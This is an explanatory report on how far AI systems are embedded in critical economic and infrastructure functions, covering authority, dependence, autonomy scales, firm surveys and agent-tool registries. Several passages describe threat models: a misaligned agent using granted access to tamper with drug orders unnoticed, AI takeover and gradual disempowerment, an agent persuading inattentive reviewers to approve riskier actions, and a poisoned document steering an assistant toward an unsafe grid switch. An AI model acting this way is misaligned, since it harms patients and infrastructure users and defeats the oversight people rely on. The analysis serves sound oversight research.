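# How deeply AI systems are embedded in critical economic and infrastructural functions

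## What does it mean for AI to be embedded in a critical function?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions from data, and it now does part of the work in many activities that a modern society relies on. Banks have used it to detect fraud for more than a decade. Grid engineers have long used it to analyse readings from meters and power plants, and security teams were scanning logs with early forms of it in the 1990s, according to *The Invisible Backbone*, a policy paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Since ChatGPT's public release in November 2022, offices, software firms and government departments have started using language models alongside these older systems.

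AI is embedded in a function to the degree that people carry out that function through AI systems. This has three parts: how much people use the systems, how much the systems may do without anyone's approval, and how much worse the function would run without them. Infrastructure operators care about this because of outages and attackers. AI safety researchers also care because a misaligned system (one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend) would start with whatever access and authority people had already given it, and with their existing dependence on it.

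### What makes a function critical

Congress wrote the standard US definition of critical infrastructure shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose "incapacity or destruction" would have "a debilitating impact on security, national economic security, national public health or safety" (42 U.S.C. 5195c).

This definition covers things rather than activities, and things are hard to count. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that officials' national database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations individually. Any count of "AI in critical infrastructure" has the same problem, because the total depends on what someone decides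 to call one item.

Partly for these reasons, federal policy shifted some of its focus from assets to functions, which are services such as electricity, network connectivity and wastewater management that must continue even when particular assets fail. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates this work for the US government, listed 55 "national critical functions" soon after its founding in 2018. Its definition closely follows the statute's wording, except that a function qualifies if its "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect.

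The new terms matter for AI because a faulty or misaligned system could easily do harm while the function it supports keeps running. A payment network that stays up but sends a small share of payments to the wrong accounts is corrupt, though arguably not incapacitated in the statute's sense, as it would be if it shut down. A critical function is therefore an activity whose failure, including going wrong while still running, would seriously harm security, the economy, public health or safety.

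CISA has also proposed tests for deciding which sectors of the economy deserve the label "critical infrastructure", for a report that the Department of Homeland Security (2021) sent to President Biden. There are five questions in the original. Americans for Responsible Innovation merges the first two, which leaves four tests:

- The sector is a coherent collection of assets, systems or networks that provides a common function to the economy, government or society.
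- Disruption could have debilitating effects on security, the economy, public health or safety.
- Existing rules and institutions do not fully deal with the sector's risks.
- The organisations involved need a standing partnership beyond the ones they already have.

A sector should pass all four tests before officials recommend designating it, though the Department of Homeland Security explicitly describes the process as a deliberation, not an algorithm that gives a yes-or-no answer. Only the first two tests also apply to a single function. The other two concern whether an official designation would be useful, which doesn't determine how critical a function is. Electricity distribution, for example, would be just as critical if its regulators already did a perfect job.

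Americans for Responsible Innovation applies the tests to the AI industry itself, which is not among the 16 designated sectors, and concludes that the president should add it. Whether the industry qualifies is a separate question from how deeply AI is embedded in critical functions, since an industry can pass every test even if its products control no valves or payments.

### Four kinds of software under one name

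Headline figures about AI tend to mix technologies that have little in common, and official definitions don't help much to separate them. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued with other US bodies and the cybersecurity agencies of six other countries, covers AI in the computers that run physical equipment. It uses the definition of AI in US federal law, which includes rule-based control routines that engineers have used for many years.

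In an imaginary power station, one program shuts down the turbine when its speed passes a limit. This program is a hand-written algorithm, which means an engineer wrote the rule and any other engineer can read it, check it and predict what it will do.

A second program warns that a bearing is likely to fail within a month. It is a learning system, which means engineers fitted it to years of vibration records instead of writing the rule themselves. The resulting pattern may be hard for anyone to explain. The program may also lose accuracy when the plant changes and new readings stop resembling the old ones, a problem known as drift.

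The shift supervisor has a third program, which summarises the night's logs and answers questions about the manuals. It is a language model, a learning system that replies in text to requests in ordinary language. Developers usually build some randomness into it, so the same question can get different answers. Its answers can also be plausible but false.

Now suppose the station's owner connects the language model to the maintenance and purchasing software, so that it can file a work order, buy the new bearing or change a setting on a pump. It has become an AI agent, a language model equipped with tools that let it take actions in other systems. The tools to watch are the action tools, with which an agent changes something outside itself. A tool that only looks up a manual is much less of a worry. (CISA and its partner agencies use "agent" more loosely and include systems that act on their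 own but combine other learning techniques.)

The third and fourth cases may use the same model, but its equipment differs, and so do the possible consequences of its errors. Yet any of the four programs could let the owner answer "yes" to a survey question about using AI, if the survey's definition is broad enough.

These technologies are also used in different parts of an industrial site. Engineers commonly describe such a site with the Purdue Model, which divides it into layers, from the sensors and motors at level 0 to the business network at levels 4 and 5. CISA and its partners say that predictive machine learning systems are typically found at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Some modern controllers at level 1 run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads.

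This description is informed but not based on counts, and the agencies' examples include potential uses as well as established ones. The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. This advice is weak evidence about what plants actually do, and if anything it suggests that somebody had proposed using the models that way.

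### Use, authority and dependence

A hypothetical hospital illustrates the other distinction. In its first year with AI, doctors read, correct and sign notes drafted by a language model. In the second year, the hospital lets an AI agent order routine drugs without a doctor's approval. By the fifth year, the pharmacy runs entirely through the system, the clerks who processed orders by hand have left, and nobody on the night shift knows how to do that work.

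In the first year, the hospital does little more than use the AI. In the second, it also gives the AI authority, which is what a system may decide or do without a person's approval. By the fifth, it also depends on the AI because it has lost its fallback, meaning the people, procedures or simpler systems that could take over if it withdrew the AI.

These three can vary separately. A hospital pharmacy can depend on a system that has no authority. A pharmacist may approve every order, but if only the system can assemble the queue of orders, check it against the stock and route it to the wards, the pharmacy stops when the system is switched off. In another hospital, an agent may have the authority to reorder bandages on its own all day, yet the hospital barely depends on it because a storekeeper with a clipboard could take over within the hour.

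Most published figures measure how much AI is used. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 survey by Ernst & Young, a consultancy that sells AI services, in which 64 percent of federal employees reported using AI applications daily or several times a week. That figure may well be right, but it does not distinguish an official who uses a chatbot to edit an email from one who uses it to decide a claim. Neither use shows whether the office could do its work next month without the tool.

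Evidence of an AI system's authority includes permission settings, spending limits and records of who approved what. Authority needs to be graded on a scale, because permission to dispense bandages without approval is much less authority than permission to dispense morphine. The best test of dependence is to switch the system off and measure how long recovery takes. If that isn't possible, dependence can be estimated from how many people can still do the work by hand and when they last did.

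The guidance from CISA and its partners also treats authority and dependence as separate problems. It recommends that operators limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve an action before it takes effect. It also calls for mechanisms that return a process to traditional automation or manual control, and warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need in an outage. A fallback procedure can therefore remain documented after staff have lost the ability to carry it out, for example because the last person who practised it has retired.

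An AI system can also have more influence than its formal authority suggests. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure from Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical electricity transmission company that installs an AI assistant to help with faults and maintenance. The assistant can only make recommendations. An attacker tampers with one of the documents it consults, and the assistant then suggests a switching action that looks right but is unsafe. The human operator, who is short of time, tired of alarms and working from incomplete information, accepts the suggestion because it seems to fit the procedures.

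The human in this scenario formally held all the authority, but in practice a good deal of it had passed to the assistant. The scenario involves an attacker, but a person who approves bad advice from a tampered model would presumably also approve it from a misaligned one. Among other remedies, Thapa and colleagues favour "bounded deployment", in which operators restrict a system's permissions and connections, keep a way to undo its actions and require human approval. Human approval failed in their own example. The limits on permissions and the ability to undo actions seem more reliable, because they do not depend on a tired person noticing a problem at three in the morning.

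### Why the starting position matters

To tamper with a hospital's drug orders, a misaligned AI system without access would have to get into the network, obtain someone's credentials, raise its permissions and learn how the ordering software works, all without being noticed. An agent that the hospital has already authorised to order drugs can skip nearly all of these steps. Its tampering is also somewhat harder to detect, because a break-in can leave failed logins and unusual connections for the security team to find, while an order from an authorised agent looks like routine work.

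If a plan has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. If p were 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, a six-step plan would succeed about 26 percent of the time and a two-step plan 64 percent.

Assuming that each step succeeds or fails independently overstates the case for measuring access, though. A system that can steal one password can probably manage the next step too, and a system that almost never fails is nearly as likely to complete six steps as two. Being granted access makes the most difference for systems of middling ability, which would probably fail from outside but might succeed from inside.

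Dependence on an AI system can make it harder for defenders to shut it down. If the hospital discovers a problem with its agent, it can suspend the agent at once, provided that somebody can process orders by hand. If nobody can, the managers have to choose between running a system they distrust and keeping the pharmacy closed. They may hesitate, and the delay helps the system whether or not it planned for it.

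In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems with roughly human-level skills could overpower humanity if they were numerous enough and sought to do so. His scenario does not require superintelligence, and on his blog, Cold Takes, he emphasises that such systems could copy themselves quickly. On this view, the danger is that AI systems deliberately seize power, and the access people have already given them would make this easier.

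*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without AI systems plotting or seizing power. Economies and states serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and citizens. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens, and human influence may weaken with it. Someone persuaded by Karnofsky will mainly want to know what authority AI systems hold, but on Kulveit and colleagues' account, dependence is closer to being the harm itself and would matter even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

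On the first view, most of the AI now in critical functions is unlikely to be the source of danger. The bearing monitor at the power station turns vibration readings into a risk score. It has no aims of its own, makes no plans, and could not use its place in the plant for some other purpose. It is narrow, unlike the general-purpose systems that Thapa and colleagues call frontier AI, which adapt to context, draw on many kinds of information, use external tools and support autonomous work across many tasks. It seems very likely that most integrated systems are narrow, though this is a judgement, not the result of a count. The description of typical industrial practice by CISA and its partners supports it, but covers only industrial sites and does not deal with whether systems have aims.

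Even where a grid or port is heavily automated, a general model would need access to the controls to influence how it runs. It might get that access if someone permits an agent to adjust the narrow systems, or lets it write and update their code.

Narrow automation can still indirectly help a more general AI system become embedded in a critical function. For example, a hospital might replace its pharmacy clerks with an ordinary learning system that is incapable of scheming, then some years later replace that system with a general-purpose agent because the agent is cheaper. From its first day, the agent would run a function that has no fallback, even though it did nothing to remove the fallback.

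## How can the authority given to an AI system be graded?

Engineers were grading the authority of machines long before anyone connected a language model to a purchasing system. The best-known scale comes from research on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how a person and a computer could share control of such vehicles, and described ten levels of automation:

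1. The person does the whole task.
2. The computer lists options.
3. The computer lists options and suggests one.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to perform it.
5. The computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer performs the whole task and always tells the person what it did.
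8. The computer performs the whole task and tells the person only if the person asks.
9. The computer performs the whole task and tells the person only if its program determines that the person should know.
10. The computer determines whether to perform the task at all, and whether to tell anyone.

Four decades later, a speaker at GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems, still included the list in their slides. Sheridan himself, though, had expressed surprise at how seriously people took the levels.

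The list mixes several different things in a single scale. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much of the choosing the computer does. From level 6, the computer no longer needs the person's approval and can act unless the person objects. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards, so a system could move from 7 to 9 without gaining permission to do anything new.

### Stages, fallbacks and roles

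Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and give each stage its own level of automation. A single level for the whole task would tell readers very little about a system that is highly automated at some stages and not at others. A weather service's software, for example, might gather and analyse readings almost entirely by itself while forecasters decide whether to issue a warning. A factory robot might weld without help but decide nothing about what to weld.

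Grading the stages separately also draws attention to systems with no formal authority. Software that filters alarms doesn't control any valves, but it determines which faults the operator hears about, and so which decisions the operator makes. Parasuraman and colleagues judge automation mainly by its effects on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, because it "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

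The best-known scale is probably the one for cars, from the standards body SAE International. At level 0 the driver does everything. A level 1 car helps with either steering or speed, and a level 2 car helps with both while the driver supervises. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, but a person must take over when it cannot continue. A level 4 car has to reach a safe state without help, though it may be restricted to certain roads or weather. A level 5 car has no such restrictions.

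Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, note that SAE levels depend on which driving tasks the car performs, where it may perform them and who provides the fallback. Including the fallback is useful because Sheridan and Verplank's list doesn't cover what happens when the computer fails. But it also makes an SAE level a mix of authority and dependence. A level 3 car and a level 4 car may have the same permission to steer and brake on the same motorway and differ only in who provides the fallback.

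For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, starts from the user's role instead. Its running example is an agent that helps to write a report on the use of generative AI in the United States:

- As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent offers searches or summaries.
- As a collaborator, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it.
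- As a consultant, the user comments on the agent's plans and drafts but cannot take over directly.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
- As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that's all.

The essay's main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can have a lot if it runs all day in the background without supervision. This seems right, and it means that benchmark scores alone don't show how much authority a system has. People may be more tempted to give authority to a better model, but they still have to decide to do so.

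The essay's definition of a user includes other AI systems, so an agent that asks another agent for permission would count as having an approver, even if no person knew about the request. For grading authority, only a person's approval counts.

### Grading an agent from its code

These scales don't include a method for finding out which level a given agent is on. Running the agent to see what it does is expensive and possibly dangerous. Cihon and colleagues instead read the agent's orchestration code, the software that passes information between the language model, its tools and its user.

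One way to grade an AI agent's authority is to score five attributes of its impact and oversight. The impact attributes are the actions the agent can take and the environment in which it runs. The oversight attributes are how freely agents interact with one another, when they must consult a person and how much of their work a person can see. Each attribute gets a lower, middle or higher autonomy score.

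The pilot used AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Developers set its "human_input_mode" to one of three values. With "always", the agent asks for a person's input after every step, which earns the lower score. With "terminate", it consults the user only about when to stop. With "never", it doesn't wait for human input. Other settings determine whether the agent may run code, and whether that code runs in a container (a sealed-off environment on the computer) or directly on the machine. A rater can check all these settings without starting the agent.

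Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications this way. Eight applications could run arbitrary code, seven had access to both the internet and the machine they ran on, and seven never consulted the user. Five got the highest autonomy score on all three attributes. The ten were popular or otherwise notable projects, not a representative sample. Some are platforms for building other agents, so their scores reflect what the platform permits, which may be much more than any particular company allows.

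The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But kappa was only 0.30 for actions. Developers can add their own tools outside AutoGen's standard settings, and raters may miss them or interpret them differently. This weakness matters because what an agent can do is a large part of its authority.

An inspector who looks only at an agent's code can also misjudge how much oversight it has. The agent may consult the user while running sub-agents that never consult anyone. Some of an agent's authority also comes from outside its code. If one copy of an agent has a read-only password and another has an administrator's, their code is identical, and an inspector would have to check their access rights to learn which one could shut down a pumping station.

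*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* criticises code inspection for missing the interaction between user and agent, and proposes "assisted evaluations". An evaluator first gives the agent a set of tasks to do alone. If the agent falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives it approvals, then advice, then closer help, until it reaches that rate. The least help it needs to do so determines its level of autonomy.

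Grading AI systems by how much help they need would be informative, but the grade would partly measure capability. Suppose two agents have the same permissions and neither has to ask before acting. If one is worse at the tasks, it will need more help and so get a lower autonomy level, although nothing stops it from acting alone and causing damage.

### The Autonomy Index

Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, proposes a single number for the autonomy of AI in infrastructure:

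AIx = (D + E + R + M) / 4

Each of the four terms runs from 0 to 1:

- D, decision independence, is the proportion of operational decisions that go ahead without a human override.
- E, execution autonomy, is the extent to which the system carries out its own decisions.
- R, real-time adaptive responsiveness, captures whether the system uses closed-loop feedback to adjust to changes around it.
- M, model self-modification capacity, captures whether the system can change its own parameters or decision policies without outside reprogramming.

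An average of this kind can hide a very high component. A purchasing agent that places every order itself, although people make most of the decisions, might score D = 0.2, E = 1, R = 0 and M = 0, which gives an index of 1.2 / 4 = 0.30. A forecasting program that retrains itself every night but cannot order anything might score D = 0, E = 0, R = 0.2 and M = 1. Its index is also 0.30, although only the purchasing agent can spend the company's money.

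An index of 0.25 could describe a system that is slightly autonomous in every respect, or one that is completely autonomous in one respect and not at all in the others. More generally, if the index is a, the highest component could be anywhere from a to the smaller of 4a and 1.

In a companion measure of how closely AI is tied to energy, data and physical systems, Nogay multiplies the components instead of averaging them, because a value near zero on any of them limits the whole. But multiplication wouldn't fix the Autonomy Index, because a system that decides, acts and adapts entirely on its own but cannot retrain itself would score 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. It would be better to publish the four components separately.

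One problem with the definition of D is that it gives the same value whether an operator approves 500 suggestions without reading them or carefully checks all 500 and finds them correct. The operator overrides nothing in either case, so D could reasonably be 1.

Nogay also assigns index values to whole sectors, such as 0.80 for finance and 0.65 for smart grids, but describes them as illustrative, so they are not evidence of how autonomous any bank or grid is.

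### Nominal and effective approval

The trouble with D is part of a wider problem. A person may formally approve an action without having any real control over it. How much control the person has depends at least on the time available, the number of requests, the information on the screen and whether refusing is a realistic option.

The time allowed for a person to approve an action can run out without anyone noticing. Even under AutoGen's "always" setting, an agent can continue after a delay if the developer has set up an automatic reply. If the person responds too slowly, a system that appears to be at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, where it acts only with the person's approval, operates closer to level 6, where it acts unless the person objects.

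A simple calculation shows whether a reviewer has time to check every request properly. If n requests arrive during a shift of length T, and a proper check takes time t, the reviewer can properly check at most a fraction T / (n × t) of them. Suppose 400 requests arrive in an eight-hour shift and each needs five minutes. Working without a break, the reviewer can check 96 of them, or 24 percent. The records may still show a person's approval for all of the other 304.

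Reviewers often rely on information from the system requesting approval. If a purchasing agent summarises its own order, the reviewer mostly judges the summary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the possibility that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. It also notes that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Unless someone has specified these actions in advance, the agent partly determines its own authority.

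A person's power to refuse depends on whether they have another way to get the work done. A pharmacist with the formal right to refuse an order may still approve nearly everything if there is no other way to get the drug to the ward.

Researchers knew about the problems of human supervision long before language models. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". In an experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people controlled a simulated system at various levels of automation, and the automation sometimes failed. Performance in normal conditions improved most when the automation carried out actions, but people relieved of that work recovered worse from the failures. The experiment was small and used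 a simulation, but it gives a reason to doubt that a person who only watches can always step in.

A more recent Anthropic study examined how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. A summary of the same study on jc-aiwiki puts the share at more than 40 percent for users with at least 750 sessions, although the default setting requires approval for each action. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 percent compared with 5 percent for beginners. They were probably still paying attention, and many seem to have switched from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it worked. A grade based only on the default setting would not reflect this change.

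An organisation could test its approval process by occasionally inserting harmless requests that a reviewer should refuse. The ordinary refusal rate is much less informative, because a rate near zero could mean either that the AI system rarely makes requests that should be refused or that the reviewer is not paying attention.

### One battery on several scales

Imagine that a power company gives an AI agent some role in running a 50-megawatt battery. Every fifteen minutes the agent reads prices, demand forecasts and the battery's charge, and selects a new output. The company could connect it in three ways:

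- The agent proposes the change, and an operator enters it by hand.
- The agent schedules the change to take effect in ten minutes unless the operator cancels it.
- The agent executes the change at once and sends the operator a message. The operator has an off-switch but cannot alter individual changes.

The Autonomy Index scores below are based on the assumptions that the operator cancels 5 percent of scheduled changes, that the scheduling and executing versions both score 1 for E and R, and that no version can retrain itself. The SAE levels are only an analogy, and all the grades below are judgements that another rater might dispute.

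| Scale | Proposes | Schedules | Executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, choosing an action | medium | high | high |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, carrying it out | low | high, with a veto | high |
| SAE levels | 0 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, user's role | operator | no clear match | observer |
| Cihon and colleagues, actions | middle | middle | middle |
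| Cihon and colleagues, human in the loop | lower | higher | higher |
| Autonomy Index | 0 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The version that only proposes scores 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the computer does all the choosing, and 0 on the SAE scale, because it controls nothing. Its Autonomy Index of 0 also depends on how decisions are counted. The index rises to 0.24 if every proposal the operator accepts counts as a decision without an override and the operator accepts 95 percent of them.

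Code inspection gives all three versions the same score for actions because they all use ready-made tools for specific purposes. It counts a tool that fetches electricity prices the same as one that discharges the battery. The Autonomy Index barely separates scheduling from executing, even though the ten-minute cancellation window is the operator's main protection. None of the five user roles clearly fits the operator of an agent that goes ahead unless told to stop. The executing version could be at SAE level 3 or 4, depending on what happens during a fault, which most of the other scales ignore.

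The same software would get the same grades if it ran a 5-kilowatt battery in someone's garage. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that use in a critical setting affects an agent's impact, but they can't assess this from the framework settings they inspect. The size of what a system controls therefore has to be recorded separately, in megawatts, dollars or another suitable unit.

### A four-step scale

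Some organisations have scales for their own fields, such as the Bank of England's autonomy categories for finance and Anthropic's levels for research work. Comparing different fields requires a coarser scale, because published evidence is rarely detailed enough to distinguish ten levels or grade four components separately.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) comes close to grading this authority by describing four modes of human oversight for AI in critical infrastructure. A person may be out of the loop, for instance when a grid must balance its load within milliseconds. A person on the loop supervises the system and can override it. A person in the loop must approve each action. A human in command sets the goals and limits within which the system works.

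Being in command is compatible with any of the other three, since people can set limits for a system whether or not they watch it afterwards. It therefore makes a poor step on a ladder. Leaving it out, and adding systems that only give advice, produces this scale:

1. The system advises. A person decides and carries out the action.
2. The system acts after approval. Nothing takes effect until a person says yes.
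3. The system acts while a person can intervene. It needs no approval, but someone is watching with the time and means to stop or reverse the action before it does serious harm.
4. The system acts without routine review. People may set its limits, read its logs later or hold an off-switch, but nobody normally follows its individual actions.

The battery agent that proposes changes is at step 1. The one that schedules them is at step 3 if somebody is watching during those ten minutes. The one that executes changes is at step 4 if its messages go to an inbox that nobody reads until morning, but it could be at step 3 if an operator monitors the messages and can switch the agent off before a bad change does serious harm.

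The grade applies to a kind of action, not to a model or a whole organisation. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise expect one system to use several modes at once. For example, an agent might adjust the battery within a narrow range at step 4, need approval to go outside that range, and only advise on repairs.

Evidence about practice, where it exists, takes priority over the written procedure. On paper, the reviewer with 400 requests a shift provides step 2 approval, but most of the actions go ahead at step 4. Often the procedure is the only evidence available, in which case the grade is nominal and may well understate the system's authority. Approval from other AI systems, however many, doesn't count as step 2, so if no person is following the actions either, the system is at step 4.

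## What do surveys and usage records show across the whole economy?

An inspector with a company's permission settings and logs can grade its AI agents separately for each kind of action. Nobody can inspect every company, so estimates for the whole economy depend on less direct evidence: surveys of firms, developers' records of how people use their models, and public registries of tools for agents.

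| Evidence | What it counts | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of firms | Firms that report using AI | How much they use it, and what it may do without approval |
| Developers' usage records | Conversations or actions on one developer's products | Other developers' products, and what happens after the model responds |
| Public tool registries | Published tools, and sometimes how often people install them | Private tools, and whether agents use the tools people install |

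None of the three directly measures dependence.

### Surveys of firms

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey produces national estimates every two weeks. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then widened the question to any business function, and the share answering yes rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, attributes this rise to the wider question rather than a sudden surge in adoption. Firms had begun to report AI used in marketing, administration and finance, which the old question did not capture.

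Neither wording is a good measure of AI use in critical functions. A water company that used AI to pay its suppliers could reasonably answer no to the old question, while one that uses AI only to draft press releases would answer yes to the new one.

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share of U.S. businesses using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026, and 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it within six months. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* reports that use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In early May, 39.7 percent of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with 33.9 percent in finance and insurance and about 14 percent in retail. *Dror Poleg’s Data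 Dashboard* charts later results from the same survey, in which roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest reported using AI on 9 August.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by their number of employees. The difference implies that the average firm that uses AI has slightly more than twice as many employees as the average firm that doesn't. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used AI.

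The 32 percent includes everyone at a firm where anybody uses AI, so it is not the share of workers who use AI. Weighting by employment also doesn't measure how critical a firm is, since a grid operator with a few hundred staff would count for much less than a restaurant chain with thousands.

Non-response is another weakness. About 117,000 businesses answered an earlier set of AI questions, a response rate of around 10 percent, according to slides on the National Academies website. With so many answers, random error is small, but the estimate could still be wrong if firms that reply differ in their AI use from firms that don't. For example, if 18 percent of the firms that replied used AI but only 12 percent of the others did, the true rate would be 12.6 percent. The bureau's weighting can correct for known differences such as firm size, but probably not for managers' greater interest in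 a survey about technology they already use.

Some private estimates are much higher. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts adoption at 46.6 percent, based on business spending. Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software, and its customers may well be keener on new technology than the average firm. Ramp's criticism of the old Census question seems fair, but the estimate from the new question is still less than half of Ramp's.

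Brookings' *Counting AI* notes that the Census Bureau did not design its survey to measure how intensively firms use AI or what share of workers and tasks it affects. Surveys of workers provide some of this information. In a Gallup panel that Brookings cites, nearly 26 percent of respondents used AI daily or frequently during the week in late 2025.

Brookings proposes adding an index of how many tokens (small units of text) developers' models process, sorted by industry and region. This would measure use better, but it would be a poor measure of how much authority AI systems have, because summarising a long report takes far more tokens than sending a pump the command to stop.

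### Public registries of agent tools

An agent needs tools to affect anything outside itself, so the tools developers publish are some evidence of what agents can do. Many of these tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that gives an agent one or more tools, such as for reading a calendar, editing a file or controlling a web browser.

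In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) catalogued 177,436 of these tools for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Stein collected 73,338 candidates from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and from projects mentioning MCP servers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stein removed duplicates and projects that no user had starred, then used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check that each remaining entry was a server. Stein kept only those with clearly defined tools, which left 19,388 servers.

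Sonnet then classified what they offered in three ways:

- Direct impact: a perception tool reads data, a reasoning tool analyses it, and an action tool changes something outside the agent.
- Generality: a narrow-purpose tool works in one restricted environment, such as a single company's software, while a general-purpose tool opens up something like the whole web or an entire computer.
- Task domain: each tool belongs to one of 12 broad kinds of work, which Stein built from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks.

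To check the results, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning labelled samples for themselves. They agreed with Sonnet on 81 percent of labels for direct impact and 78 percent for task domain. The six who also labelled generality agreed with Sonnet on 72 percent of those labels.

The last two percentages are less impressive than they look. Sonnet assigned 68 percent of servers to software and IT, so a rater who always gave that answer would have agreed with Sonnet about 68 percent of the time. About 21 percent of servers counted as general-purpose, so a rater who called every server narrow would have agreed about 79 percent of the time, more often than the experts did. The label for direct impact is the most reliable, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7, compared with about 0.3 for the other two.

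The study's main finding, fortunately, depends on that label. Action tools rose from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21 to 71 percent. The starting share is based on little data, because there were still only about 80,000 downloads a month in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study, gives a starting share of 24 percent, which barely changes the trend.

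Action tools make up 36 percent of published tools, so their much higher share of downloads reflects the popularity of certain servers. On NPM, one of the two software libraries that supplied the download data, 13 servers account for 79 percent of downloads. If Sonnet misclassified one or two of these, the shares could shift noticeably.

General-purpose tools grew from 41 to 50 percent of downloads, although this trend is based on the weakest of the labels. Of these general-purpose downloads, 94 percent were of tools that can act. Such tools make agents harder to monitor, because a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious use, while an agent with a web browser might read the news or change a hospital's drug order. Stein acknowledges that the more agents rely on general tools, the less people can learn from a registry about what agents do in any particular sector.

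Software development and IT account for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads. Business, finance and customer service come next, with 18 percent of the tools. (The institute's summary gives 14 percent, which matches their share of servers.) Tools for several other kinds of critical work are rare:

| Kind of work | Servers | Tools | Share of all tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government regulation and public safety | 336 | 3,423 | 1.9% |
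| Healthcare | 186 | 1,642 | 0.9% |
| Transport and logistics | 190 | 1,358 | 0.8% |
| Industry and agriculture | 59 | 664 | 0.4% |
| Energy and power systems | 19 | 199 | 0.1% |

This is good evidence that few developers publish agent tools for power systems, but it is weak evidence about whether power systems use agents, because a utility is very unlikely to publish the code that connects an agent to its control room. The software category may also include some critical uses, since a tool for managing databases counts as IT even if the database belongs to a hospital or a port.

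Stein also estimated the stakes of the work these tools do, using an O\*NET survey in which workers rated how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance had more tools for high-stakes work than the general pattern predicted, including a growing number that make payments. But the scores rate whole occupations, and a tool may do only the safer parts of a job. Published medical tools, for example, tend to process images and do not authorise prescriptions.

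AI systems also increasingly help write the tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the method detects only traces that coding agents leave in a project's files and history. If agents start building their own tools whenever they need them, fewer tools may reach a public registry.

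### Why a download is not a use

A download shows that a computer fetched a copy of a server, but not how much the server was used. One developer might install a server and try it only once. Another might run a coding agent on a fresh virtual machine every morning and download the same server each time. A bank could download a server once, store a copy internally and let its agents use it a million times. Servers that run remotely may need no download.

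The download figures cover 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. They also rely on the crude assumption that each installation means one use of every tool on the server. Installing a server with nine action tools and one search tool therefore adds nine uses of action tools to the total, even if the agent only ever searches.

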